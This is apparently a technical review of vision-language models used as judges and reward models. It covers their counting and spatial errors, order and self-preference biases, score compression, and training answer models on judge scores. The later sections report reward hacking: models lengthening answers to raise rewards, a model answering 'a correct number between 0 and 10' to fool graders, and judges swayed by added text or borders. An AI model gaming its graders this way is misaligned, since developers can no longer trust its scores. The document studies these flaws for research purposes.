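With only 55 pairs, the counting scores have a margin of error of about 12 points. Counting accuracy also depends on how the objects are arranged. In BlindTest, all four VLMs could usually count five overlapping circles, but with six, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, presumably because the Olympic logo has five rings. A judge might therefore correctly count seven balloons spread across a sky but miscount seven in a bunch.

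In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson tested whether judges could tell if a generated image placed one household object above, below, left or right of another, as the prompt required. GPT-4o was right 75.2% of the time and a human evaluator 99%. A small VLM fine-tuned on the task reached 91.2%, so training can fix much of this weakness.

Attribute binding means giving each property to the right object. If the prompt is "a blue cat and a red car" and the image shows a red cat and a blue car, the image still contains a cat, a car, something blue and something red. This may be why attributes were the hardest category for both GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

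Judges' errors on hands and limbs are harder to fix. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with impossible joint angles. GPT-4o classified 51.6% correctly, about the same as guessing, while the human evaluator got 78.2%. A small VLM reached only 57.6% after fine-tuning. The large models tended to label normal but energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their accuracy was still between 46% and 54%. The researchers blame encoders trained on captions. A generator trained on such a judge might learn to avoid energetic poses without drawing better limbs.

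Neither study reports a separate accuracy for garbled lettering. The closest evidence comes from BlindTest, where VLMs asked to name the circled letter in a string were right 79.4% of the time. They did slightly better with real words than with a random string, which suggests that they partly guess from the expected spelling. The same guessing could lead a judge to read "BAKREY" on a shop sign as "BAKERY".

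The high scores for distorted faces and objects probably overstate how well judges find local distortions in practice, because each damaged image came with its clean original. A GRPO group seldom contains two images that differ only in one small region. Parthasarathy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between GPT-4o's and people's ratings of artefacts in ordinary pairs of generated images.

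### Reacting to changes that shouldn't matter

A judge can also respond to differences that have nothing to do with the prompt. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this with FRAME, a set of 500 DALL-E 3 images that match their prompts to varying degrees. They altered the images without improving the match and had eight judges score both versions. The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, where the effects were among the largest.

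| Judge | Original | Brighter | Black border | Added text | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.42 |

Added text had the most consistent effect, raising every judge's average score. Most other changes had small and less consistent effects. The average score GPT-4o gave rose in 23 of 34 combinations of image type and alteration, compared with about 17 if the changes had moved scores up or down at random. Some increases may have been corrections, because boxes can help a judge find objects it had overlooked. Hwang and colleagues don't report whether the alterations made the scores agree more or less with human ratings.

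Small effects can still matter in GRPO. If eight images match the prompt equally well, an extra few hundredths of a point for brightness could decide which of them the generator learns from.

Warning GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes made little difference. Brightening images raised the judge's average score by 5.9% with an ordinary prompt, 6.2% with the warning, and 5.7% when the prompt told it to reason first. Black borders raised the score by 10.4%, 10.1% and 7.4%, respectively. Altered images also won more often when the judge compared them directly with unaltered ones. People can exploit these weaknesses, so a judge's score is weaker evidence when whoever supplies the image benefits from a high one.

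### Helping the judge see

Higher resolution had little effect in three of these studies. On the CLIP-blind patterns, it raised the original CLIP's score only from 19.3% to 20.0% and lowered the scores of two other encoders. Image size also made little difference to overall BlindTest scores or to Vo and colleagues' results. But many of the test images show large, clear shapes, so the results are weaker evidence about small details such as fingers, which can blur together when an image is shrunk.

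The evidence for cropping is better. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their altered images, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the familiar version fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. A crop also lets the encoder use all its tokens on one region. But nobody knows in advance where a flaw will be. A developer could use a detector to find every hand, face and sign and have the judge inspect each one separately, though this would take several extra calls per image.

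A judge given tools may not use them. In Vo and colleagues' test, access to code that could crop and zoom raised o4-mini's counting accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%, because the model used it on 29.66% of questions. Running the tools on every image would be safer. An object detector can count cups, and a text reader can transcribe a sign so that a program can compare it letter by letter with the wording in the prompt. Each tool does a narrow job, though, and a detector that finds dogs doesn't normally count their legs. VLMs trained specifically to count did better on the altered images but still averaged only 36.02%.

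Another option is to change the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* combined DINOv2's features with CLIP's in a LLaVA model. Blending the features improved the model's grasp of visual detail, but the model got worse at following instructions as DINOv2's share grew. Interleaving tokens from both encoders improved its grasp of visual detail without making it worse at following instructions.

People can also mark the defects directly. RichHF-18K, which Liang and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 18,000 generated images on which annotators marked the regions that looked implausible or didn't fit the prompt. They also marked the prompt words that each image missed or got wrong, and rated the image on several scales. A reward model can learn from these marks where a defect is, such as in a malformed hand, which a preference pair doesn't record. Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict the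 marked regions and used its predictions to repaint flawed areas. The images came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion, so a judge trained on them may need new annotations to recognise the subtler mistakes of current generators.

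## Correcting for answer order, self-preference and score scale

A judge that reads an image correctly can still misjudge an answer because of the answer's position in the comparison, which model wrote it, or how the judge uses its rating scale. These errors have little to do with the answer's content, so developers can often measure and reduce them without a better VLM.

### Answer order

To test for position bias, a developer has the judge compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose a judge does this for 100 pairs that people have labelled. It picks the better answer in both orders on 60 pairs and the worse answer in both orders on 15. On the remaining 25 its verdict flips, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy over all 200 verdicts is:

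(2 × 60 + 25) / 200 = 72.5%

Without the flipped pairs, the judge's accuracy is 60/75, or 80%. Excluding those pairs doesn't make the judge any better, because the 80% covers only three quarters of the pairs, probably the easier ones.

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench. The model was right in both answer orders on 52.9% of pairs and changed its choice with the order on 19.9%, which leaves 27.2% where it was wrong in both. Discarding the pairs where its choice changed would raise its accuracy from 62.9% to about 66%. Most of its mistakes were the same in both orders, so reversing the order can't reveal them.

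Flip rates vary widely between judges and tasks.

| Judge | Task | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers about images | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | Answers about images | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answers about images | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Generated images | 45% |
| Least stable of five judges | Edited images | 61% |

The first three rows come from Jwa and colleagues' tests on VL-RewardBench. Claude's rate may be too high because some of its replies probably contained no usable verdict. If every change were a flip between the right and the wrong answer, its accuracy would be 58%, but the paper reports 47%. The Qwen figure comes from *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, which used closely matched images that people had ranked in the top three of nine.

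The last row comes from *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026), which also repeated the same comparisons without changing the order. Only 1.0% to 10.5% of verdicts reversed, so random variation can't explain most of the 61%. A judge can therefore be very repeatable and still biased, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found for judges of text.

If the judge may declare a tie, a developer should also separate full reversals from pairs that the judge calls tied in only one order, as *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) does. A tie in only one order is a milder inconsistency, and combining the two makes a judge that switches between a tie and a preference look as unstable as one that reverses its preference.

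Changing the labels on images doesn't stop a judge from favoring the first one. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen judge chose among three or four images and picked the first 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. The rate was 51.8% when arbitrary two-character codes replaced the letters A to D. Better criteria help. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B written criteria derived from examples of human preferences, and its accuracy on image pairs in reversed order rose from 49.9% to 79.8%, though some difference between the two orders remained.

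### What to do with flipped pairs

Developers building a DPO dataset can discard flipped pairs, but this removes many of the close comparisons, as dropping ties does. Jwa and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 write new grading instructions for the flipped pairs only, and revise them as it went along. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8%, but it processed 3.9 times as much text in total.

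Discarding is harder in GRPO, which needs a score for every output. Counting a flip as a tie avoids the gap but loses information about how confident the judge was each time. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* introduces Swap-Pair, which keeps this information by adding the judge's log-odds from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives image A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 40% chance when A comes second:

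log(0.8 / 0.2) + log(0.4 / 0.6) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

The judge's verdict changes when the images are swapped, but the log-odds for A over B, summed across both orders, are positive, so the result favours A. If coming first adds a fixed bonus to an image's log-odds, the bonus cancels in the sum because each image comes first once. The method needs the judge's token probabilities, so it doesn't work directly with a service that returns only text.

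The researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B choose the best of eight images and used HPSv2.1 to measure the improvement over a random choice. Judging each pair in one order captured 47.7% of the largest possible improvement, counting verdicts that flipped when the order was reversed as ties captured 56.1%, and adding log-odds captured 64.2%. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each kind of reward. HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original's on 62.6% of prompts after one-order training, 63.2% with flips as ties, and 66.4% with added log-odds.

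People saw smaller differences, preferring images from the Swap-Pair model to those from the one-order model in 54.6% of judgments. They preferred them to images from the model trained with flips as ties in 53.1%, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

When comparing two images from a group, the one-order reward always put the lower-numbered image first, and the first image won 62.5% of comparisons. The average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for image 1 to 0.376 for image 8, although the numbering was arbitrary. The generator can't learn to make its images come first, so this mostly adds noise to training. Varying the order so that each image comes first about half the time would reduce the noise without extra judge calls.

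Showing all eight images at once makes order matter more. Shuffling them changed the judge's top choice in 62.5% of groups and flipped the sign of at least one image's advantage in 89%. Averaging over eight rotations of the order reduced the share of groups whose top choice changed to 25%.

The other images in the message also affect the choice. The researchers took sets of three good images and added a fourth that the judge rated worse than the top two. They tried up to 50 different worse images per set, one at a time. In 40.1% of sets, Qwen3-VL-8B's winner depended on which worse image they added, compared with 9.0% when they added near-identical copies of a single worse image. Swap-Pair reduced this difference from 31.1 points to 1.4, because it never shows the judge more than two images at once.

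A judge can still agree poorly with people after correction for answer order. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch et al., 2026) compared nine judges and scorers with professional designers on posters, logos and similar work. After correction for position bias, none agreed with the majority of five designers more than 55% of the time, while the estimated ceiling for a single designer was 74.1%.

### Self-preference

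GPT-4V gave its own answers the highest ratings in VLFeedback, but those answers may have been the best. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tried to separate quality from favouritism by comparing each judge with many others. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, or 54,000 captions in total. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

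The raw averages aren't comparable. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.82 and Molmo gave 0.49. The method, Philautia-Eval, therefore first standardises each judge's average scores for the 12 caption writers, so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then standardises the 12 judges' results for each caption writer, so that a good writer doesn't look as if every judge favours it. A model's philautia score is the final value for its own captions:

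philautia score = (model's rating of itself − average rating from all 12 judges) / standard deviation of the 12 ratings

Suppose that after the first step a model rates its own captions at 1.4, while the 12 judges' ratings of those captions average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The model's philautia score is (1.4 − 0.6)/0.4 = 2.

All 12 models had positive scores, both with and without reference captions. If positive and negative scores were equally likely and independent, the chance of 12 positives would be 1 in 4,096. With references, InternVL2.5-8B scored highest, at 3.02, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. GPT-4o scored 0.55.

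With 12 judges, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.32, so InternVL was almost alone in its opinion of its own captions. But the score measures how unusual a rating is among the judges, not how many points the model adds to its own work. A single outlying judge can also distort it. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that the standard deviation grew and Qwen's philautia score was 0.49, compared with 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5 was excluded.

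In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0. A model that misreads an image when writing a caption may misread it the same way when judging, which would look like self-preference. Koyama and colleagues propose another explanation, that judges favour wording they would likely produce themselves.

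### Favouritism within model families

Both explanations would also apply to models with shared components or training data. Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision have different developers from Qwen2.5-VL, but all four are built on Qwen language models. Of the 12 ratings these models gave one another, nine were higher than the average judge's. Random ratings would produce nine or more about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

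LLaVA-1.5 also favoured LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, which both inherited parts of its training pipeline, with values of 1.40 and 1.30. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other too, though they aren't known to be related. A developer looking for an independent judge should check which language model the judge uses as well as who released it, but these checks can't rule out favouritism.

### What the measure cannot establish

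Philautia-Eval treats the average judge as the standard of quality. If Gemini correctly recognised a rare bird that the other 11 models missed, its higher rating of its own caption would count as self-preference. If all 12 judges overrated the same flowery style, the method would find no bias. Only human ratings of the same captions could distinguish these cases, and this analysis doesn't include any.

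*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' preferences with those of humans and other judges, though only for text. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own answers, was biased against GPT-4's, and LLaMA-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. Self-preference therefore seems common but not universal in text judges.

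Koyama and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with Pomms, a weighted combination of several judges whose weights were learned from about 26,000 human ratings of captions. The five-judge version included GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B. On captions by InternVL, it reduced the bias value from 3.03, for InternVL's own rating, to 0.34, and on captions by GPT-4o, from 1.08 to 0.23.

Some of this improvement comes from how bias is measured, because combining judges moves the score towards the average that defines zero bias. Agreement with people is a more independent test, and it hardly changed. The five-judge panel's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.564 on one dataset, compared with 0.561 for GPT-4o alone, and 0.590 on another, compared with 0.615. A panel of GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle2 did slightly better than GPT-4o alone on both, at 0.566 and 0.627.

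### Clustered scores and rounding

Many judges use only part of their rating scale. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three judges with human ratings from 1 to 5 on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark. Their results imply these average ratings for the worst and best answers:

| Judge | Answers people rated 1 | Answers people rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
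| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 2.73 | 4.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 2.98 | 3.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.89 | 4.13 |

When human ratings of two answers differ by four points, Phi-4's scores differ by only about one. Some of this shrinkage would happen even with a perfect judge, because each human rating came from one person. An answer that a strict rater gave a 1 might well get a 2 from someone else.

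Compressing the scores does no harm by itself in GRPO, because GRPO's formula removes any added constant and any uniform scaling, but it doesn't remove rounding errors. In this example, four outputs deserve scores of 6, 7, 7.4 and 8, but the judge halves each score, adds 4 and rounds to a whole number.

| Deserved score | Compressed score | Advantage for either | Rounded score | Advantage after rounding |
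|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | −1.51 | 7 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 7.5 | −0.14 | 8 | +0.58 |
| 7.4 | 7.7 | +0.41 | 8 | +0.58 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.24 | 8 | +0.58 |

After rounding, GRPO rewards the second-worst output as much as the best. Without compression, the deserved scores would have rounded to 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the best output would still have scored highest. Compression also changes how much data developers keep when they filter with a fixed threshold. With a minimum score of 7.5, they would keep one of these four outputs before compression and three after it.

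A finer scale reduces ties. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a VLM's ratings tied in 26.9% of 275 comparisons on a three-point scale and 13.8% on a five-point scale, close to the 13.1% for people. But fewer ties aren't always better. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* could declare ties but did so far less often than people, who called 72% of answer pairs equally truthful. Training on these judgements would reward differences that people don't recognise.

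The expected score, which *TrustJudge* (2025) also recommends, avoids rounding. It helps less when the judge is very confident. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on one rating in 83% of Kumar and colleagues' cases, compared with 26% for LLaVA-Critic. If a judge gives 99% probability to a rating of 7 and 1% to a rating of 8, the expected score is 7.01. This breaks a tie with an output at exactly 7.00 but creates one of the near-ties that GRPO magnifies.

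### Variation between runs

A judge may also give the same output different ratings on different runs. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues repeated each judgment six times. GPT-4V gave the same score in more than half of the runs for 61% of answers, while Gemini did so for 5%.

Newer judges' ratings still vary when they score the same image again. Huang, Song and Chen had five judges re-rate 200 edited images on scales from 1 to 10. On average, GPT-5.5's ratings moved by about one point, Gemini 3.5's by about 1.4 and Kimi K2.5's by only 0.2. Averaging four independent ratings would halve this random error and break some ties, but it takes four times as many calls.

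### Panels of judges share errors

A panel can correct for one judge's peculiarities, but not for mistakes that most of its members make. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 text judges on 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. The five best agreed more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with their overall error rate of 38%.

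All five judges gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of judgments. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong less than 1% of the time (0.38⁵ = 0.8%). Hard comparisons explain some of the overlap, and debatable human labels may explain some too, since only one annotator judged each pair before a reviewer checked the result. A majority vote among the five scored 48.9 on macro-F1, slightly below the 49.4 of the best single judge. Adding weaker judges lowered the score further, to 45.7 with all 12. Choosing judges from different families wouldn't have helped much, because judges from the same family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families did.

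Kumar and colleagues found some similar evidence for images. They used judges' rating probabilities to predict a range that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, the range averaged 2.85 points. Adding the other two judges widened it to 3.14 points, so they added more noise than information.

### What a training loop can afford

Using expected scores is the correction that requires the least extra computation, because the judge has already computed the probabilities. Choosing a judge that doesn't share a language model with the generator or answer model also adds no calls. Self-preference matters less within a GRPO group, because all the outputs come from the same model and a uniform bonus cancels.

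Judging pairs in both orders is practical with a small judge that answers in one token. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, each training step used eight groups of eight images, which required 448 comparisons. A step took 81.2 seconds, compared with 43.6 when the judge ranked each group in one call. However, the Swap-Pair model beat the original on 66.4% of prompts after 200 steps and 4.5 GPU-hours, while the model trained on one-call rankings did so on 58.6% after 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours.

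The method takes much longer with slower judges or larger groups. If each comparison took three seconds because the judge wrote a short reason, 448 comparisons would take 22 minutes on one copy of the judge. A group of 24 images needs 552 calls instead of 56. A five-judge panel multiplies the number of calls by five. The panel therefore makes more sense for labelling a fixed dataset with answers from several models, where self-preference doesn't cancel.

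## Training answer and caption models on judge scores, including their own

To train an answer model on a judge's scores, developers have the model generate several answers to each question about an image, have the judge score them, update the model on the scores using DPO or GRPO, and repeat. The result depends heavily on what information the judge has that the answer model lacks. This information might come from a human-written caption, a known correct answer, or training on other labelled images. In self-rewarding, where a model scores its own outputs, the judge may have none of these.

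### LLaVA-RLHF and longer answers

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they believe was the first VLM to learn from human feedback through reinforcement learning. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons and told the raters to consider helpfulness only if both answers hallucinated equally. They trained a 13B reward model on these comparisons, then used its scores to train a 7B answer model on about 72,000 questions.

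Before this training, the answer model scored 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades, and 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score at 1.8. Sun and colleagues found that the model had raised its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. They had built the reward model from the same kind of VLM as the answer model, so it often missed the answer model's hallucinations.

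To solve this, the researchers gave the reward model facts about the image. These were five human-written captions for photographs from the COCO dataset, and written explanations of the correct answer for some other questions. If an answer mentions a skateboard and none of the captions do, the reward model can score it lower without any improvement in its vision. The researchers also penalised long answers, as well as wrong answers to questions with a known answer. With all these changes, the LLaVA-Bench score rose to 94.1 and the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the captions and the penalties, and MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the evidence for the captions is fairly weak.

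One of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer also looks doubtful. The question is where a photograph was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". LLaVA-RLHF's answer was George Bush Intercontinental Airport, with the claim that the sign gave the airport's name. Houston has two large airports, so unless the sign contains more than the slogan, the claim about the sign is made up.

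Reward scores were much less useful for filtering existing data. When the researchers used the reward model to discard 30% to 70% of LLaVA's original training conversations, the LLaVA-Bench score rose only from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8. They suggest this was partly because filtering never shows the model its own bad answers.

### When the judge has the correct answer

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a much larger training run, covering mathematics, charts, documents, video and other tasks. Most of its graders compare the answer model's response with a known correct answer, using a program where possible and a model judge where the wording can vary. In a pilot experiment, after more than 500 training iterations, the answer model had learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some judges accepted this response even though they had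 been given the correct answer.

The damage can also spread between tasks. In one run, the grader for science and mathematics was good, but the grader for questions about several images was easy to fool. After step 150, results on science and mathematics benchmarks dropped sharply too. All the tasks train the same network, so updates that exploit one grader can damage skills that another grader measures correctly.

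A larger answer model reduces such problems but does not solve them. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, using a crude rule that favoured refusals. The reward rose, but a much larger judge, not used in this training, classified 42.6% of the 2B model's outputs as reward hacking. The rate fell to 18.3% for the 32B model, but the judge rated 54.9% of that model's answers worse than its answers before reinforcement learning.

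### Captions can become longer or shorter

Reward hacking can make outputs shorter as well as longer. *CapRL* (2025) reports that model judges can push captions towards either verbosity or brevity. In *BalCapRL* (2026), a model trained without a length penalty wrote shorter captions than the starting model, possibly because a short caption has fewer chances to be wrong. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that, as a caption gets longer, the VLM relies more on the text it has already written and less on the image, and hallucinates more.

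*CapRL* scores a caption by whether a language model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone, rather than by a judge's opinion. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), adds a length penalty because a model could otherwise list everything to cover the possible answers. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training visual reasoning, penalizes length only when a response comes within 2,048 tokens of the maximum. This discourages runaway outputs but doesn't affect a padded caption of 300 words.

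### Why a model might learn from its own verdicts

A model can sometimes check an answer more reliably than it can produce one, especially if it checks one claim at a time, as the judge in RLAIF-V did. The LLaVA-Critic experiments also support self-rewarding, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B produced most of the improvement by judging its own answers without being trained as a judge.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, derive a condition for when a reward helps. For an idealised update on a single question, they show that:

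rate of change in accuracy = covariance(reward, correctness) / standard deviation of reward

The covariance is positive when correct answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. As long as that holds, the judge can make frequent mistakes and doesn't need to be more accurate than the answer model. The formula treats each question separately, but updates for one question also affect others, so it is only a guide to what GRPO does.

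The same formula shows how a model can reinforce its own errors. If a VLM counts four legs on a five-legged dog, it will usually answer "four", and it will probably count four again when it checks the answer. The correct answer then gets a lower reward than the wrong one, and each update makes the wrong answer more likely. GRPO removes a bonus that a judge gives to all of its own answers, but not a preference for one misreading.

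### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, tried to reduce this risk by adding a signal from outside the answer model. The model, LLaVA-1.5, writes its answer one sentence at a time, with several candidates for each sentence. Each candidate's reward is:

reward = 0.9 × image similarity + 0.1 × sentence probability

The image similarity is 100 times the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the sentence, with negative values set to zero. The sentence probability is the product of the probabilities that LLaVA gave to the sentence's tokens. The search continues from the best and worst candidates, and the finished answers with the highest and lowest total rewards form a preference pair for DPO. The updated model then repeats the process on the same roughly 13,000 images and prompts.

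As written, the formula gives the model's own probability almost no influence. A cosine similarity of 0.30 adds 27 to the reward, while a 15-token sentence with a probability of 0.8 per token adds 0.0035. The reported rewards are around 0.5, so the experiments evidently used a different scale.

The table shows the results of five rounds. The average covers 12 benchmark scores, and the hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image.

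| Rounds | 7B average | 7B hallucination | 7B length | 13B average | 13B hallucination | 13B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6 | 48.8% | 89.0 | 68.1 | 48.3% | 89.7 |
| 1 | 71.0 | 26.6% | 80.6 | 71.0 | 36.0% | 98.9 |
| 2 | 71.7 | 23.0% | 82.6 | 71.0 | 36.0% | 105.0 |
| 3 | 72.1 | 21.0% | 83.3 | 72.0 | 28.0% | 107.8 |
| 4 | 72.2 | 19.0% | 81.3 | 71.8 | 27.4% | 112.3 |
| 5 | 72.4 | 18.3% | 82.1 | 71.7 | 28.0% | 102.4 |

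About three quarters of the 7B model's gain came in the first round, and the 13B model's average peaked after the third. Gains probably slowed partly because the preference pairs became less informative. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers fell from 0.033 in the first round to 0.025 in the second, then stayed about the same.

The total reward is the sum of the sentence rewards, which are never negative, so an extra sentence never lowers it. Over three rounds, the 13B model's answers became 20% longer, but the 7B model's became slightly shorter, so this reward rule alone doesn't determine length.

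More than half of the 7B model's average gain comes from two measures of object hallucination. This fits with CLIP recognising objects better than the relations between them. On GQA, which includes many questions about such relations, the score rose only from 62.0 to 62.4. LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP vision encoder, so CLIP's scores may miss many of the same details that the model misses.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with plain self-rewarding, in which LLaVA picks the better of two of its own answers. Plain self-rewarding cut the 7B model's hallucination rate from 48.8% to 24.0%, close to the 21.0% from three rounds of the calibrated method. The difference was clearer in conversation, where plain self-rewarding lowered the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score from 63.4 to 61.2 and the calibrated method raised it to 71.1.

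### Rewarding a description that replaces the image

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to write image descriptions and to test them. In the first pass, the model receives the image and question, then writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, it receives only the question and the description. The description earns a reward of 1 if the model still reaches the correct answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer from the first pass earns its own reward, and the method computes a separate advantage for each reward.

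Both rewards require knowing the correct answer, so Vision-SR1 is self-rewarding only in the sense that the model reads the descriptions itself. Its training set has about 47,000 examples with known answers. To measure what the description reward adds, the researchers also trained each model on the same examples with the answer reward alone. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
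|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the Qwen models, most of the gain came from the known answers. The description reward added 1.5 to 1.7 points and increased training time by about a fifth. It mattered more for MiMo, where it added 3.5 of the 5.1 points.

A description is rewarded when this model, given this question, reaches the right answer after reading it, even if the description is inaccurate. For example, if the question is how many cups are on a table, the description "three cups, next to a sleeping dog" earns the full reward when there are three cups and no dog. The model could also work out the answer while looking at the image and write "the correct option is B" in the description, so that it only has to copy the answer in the second pass. And if the question is what colour a banana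 is, the model may answer correctly in the second pass whatever the description contains.

Multiple-choice questions add another problem, because with four options a reader with no useful information will still be right a quarter of the time. One way to reduce the credit for guessing would be to run the second pass both with and without the description, and reward only the improvement that the description brings. An accurate description can also earn nothing because the reader makes an arithmetic mistake.

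Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly but wrote a description that was not enough for another VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do the same. For the 3B model, the description reward lowered the unweighted average of this rate over the seven benchmarks from 9.1% to 8.4%. For the 7B model, the average was 8.7% with or without the reward, and the rate rose on three benchmarks, including from 10.8% to 13.4% on photographs of real scenes. (The paper's averages for the 7B model are 10.1% and 9.8%, perhaps because it weights the benchmarks differently.) The evidence that Vision-SR1 makes larger models rely more on the image is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves their answers.

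### Majority votes and a judge trained on labelled data

Test-time reinforcement learning adapts a model to new images without known answers. A common method, TTRL, samples many answers to each question and rewards those that match the majority. TTRV instead rewards each answer mainly by the fraction of samples that match it.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki show how rewarding a model's answers by how often it gives them can go wrong. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird" in 4. If the other seven answers were all different, GRPO would turn these frequencies into an advantage of +0.72 for "bird" and −1.16 for "hummingbird". After training with TTRV, all 32 samples were "bird".

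Their alternative adds a judge, which is the same VLM with a small set of extra weights. They train it on labelled data to decide whether a proposed answer is correct, then freeze it while the answer model learns from 500 unlabelled questions. The labelled data includes training examples from some of the question-answering benchmarks, such as OCR-VQA, but none from VizWiz, PixMo-Count or ChartQA. It never includes labels for the questions used in adaptation or testing. Each distinct answer gets a combined score:

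combined score = log(P(yes) / P(no)) + w × log(vote share)

The reward is the exponential of this score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the distinct answers. With w at 1, the value used for naming objects, "hummingbird" gets a higher reward than "bird" if the judge's log-odds for it are at least 1.66 higher, because log(21/4) is about 1.66. The judge's scores can therefore reverse the result of the vote when the judge is confident, but have little effect when it is unsure.

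The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For comparison, the last column gives its accuracy after fine-tuning directly on the labelled data, without the judge.

| Test | Before | Vote share | Judge-guided | Fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 40.4 | 30.0 | 58.6 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 44.6 | 35.2 | 52.9 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.5 | 39.3 | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| OCR-VQA | 52.1 | 64.5 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
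| VizWiz | 26.3 | 24.7 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| PixMo-Count | 62.5 | 59.4 | 66.8 | 61.2 |

Voting reduced accuracy on the three object-naming tests but improved it considerably on OCR-VQA, which asks about book covers. The judge-guided method beat voting on every test, but it also learned from labels, which voting did not use. Fine-tuning on those labels is a fairer comparison. The judge-guided method usually beat fine-tuning by two to eight points but did slightly worse on OCR-VQA.

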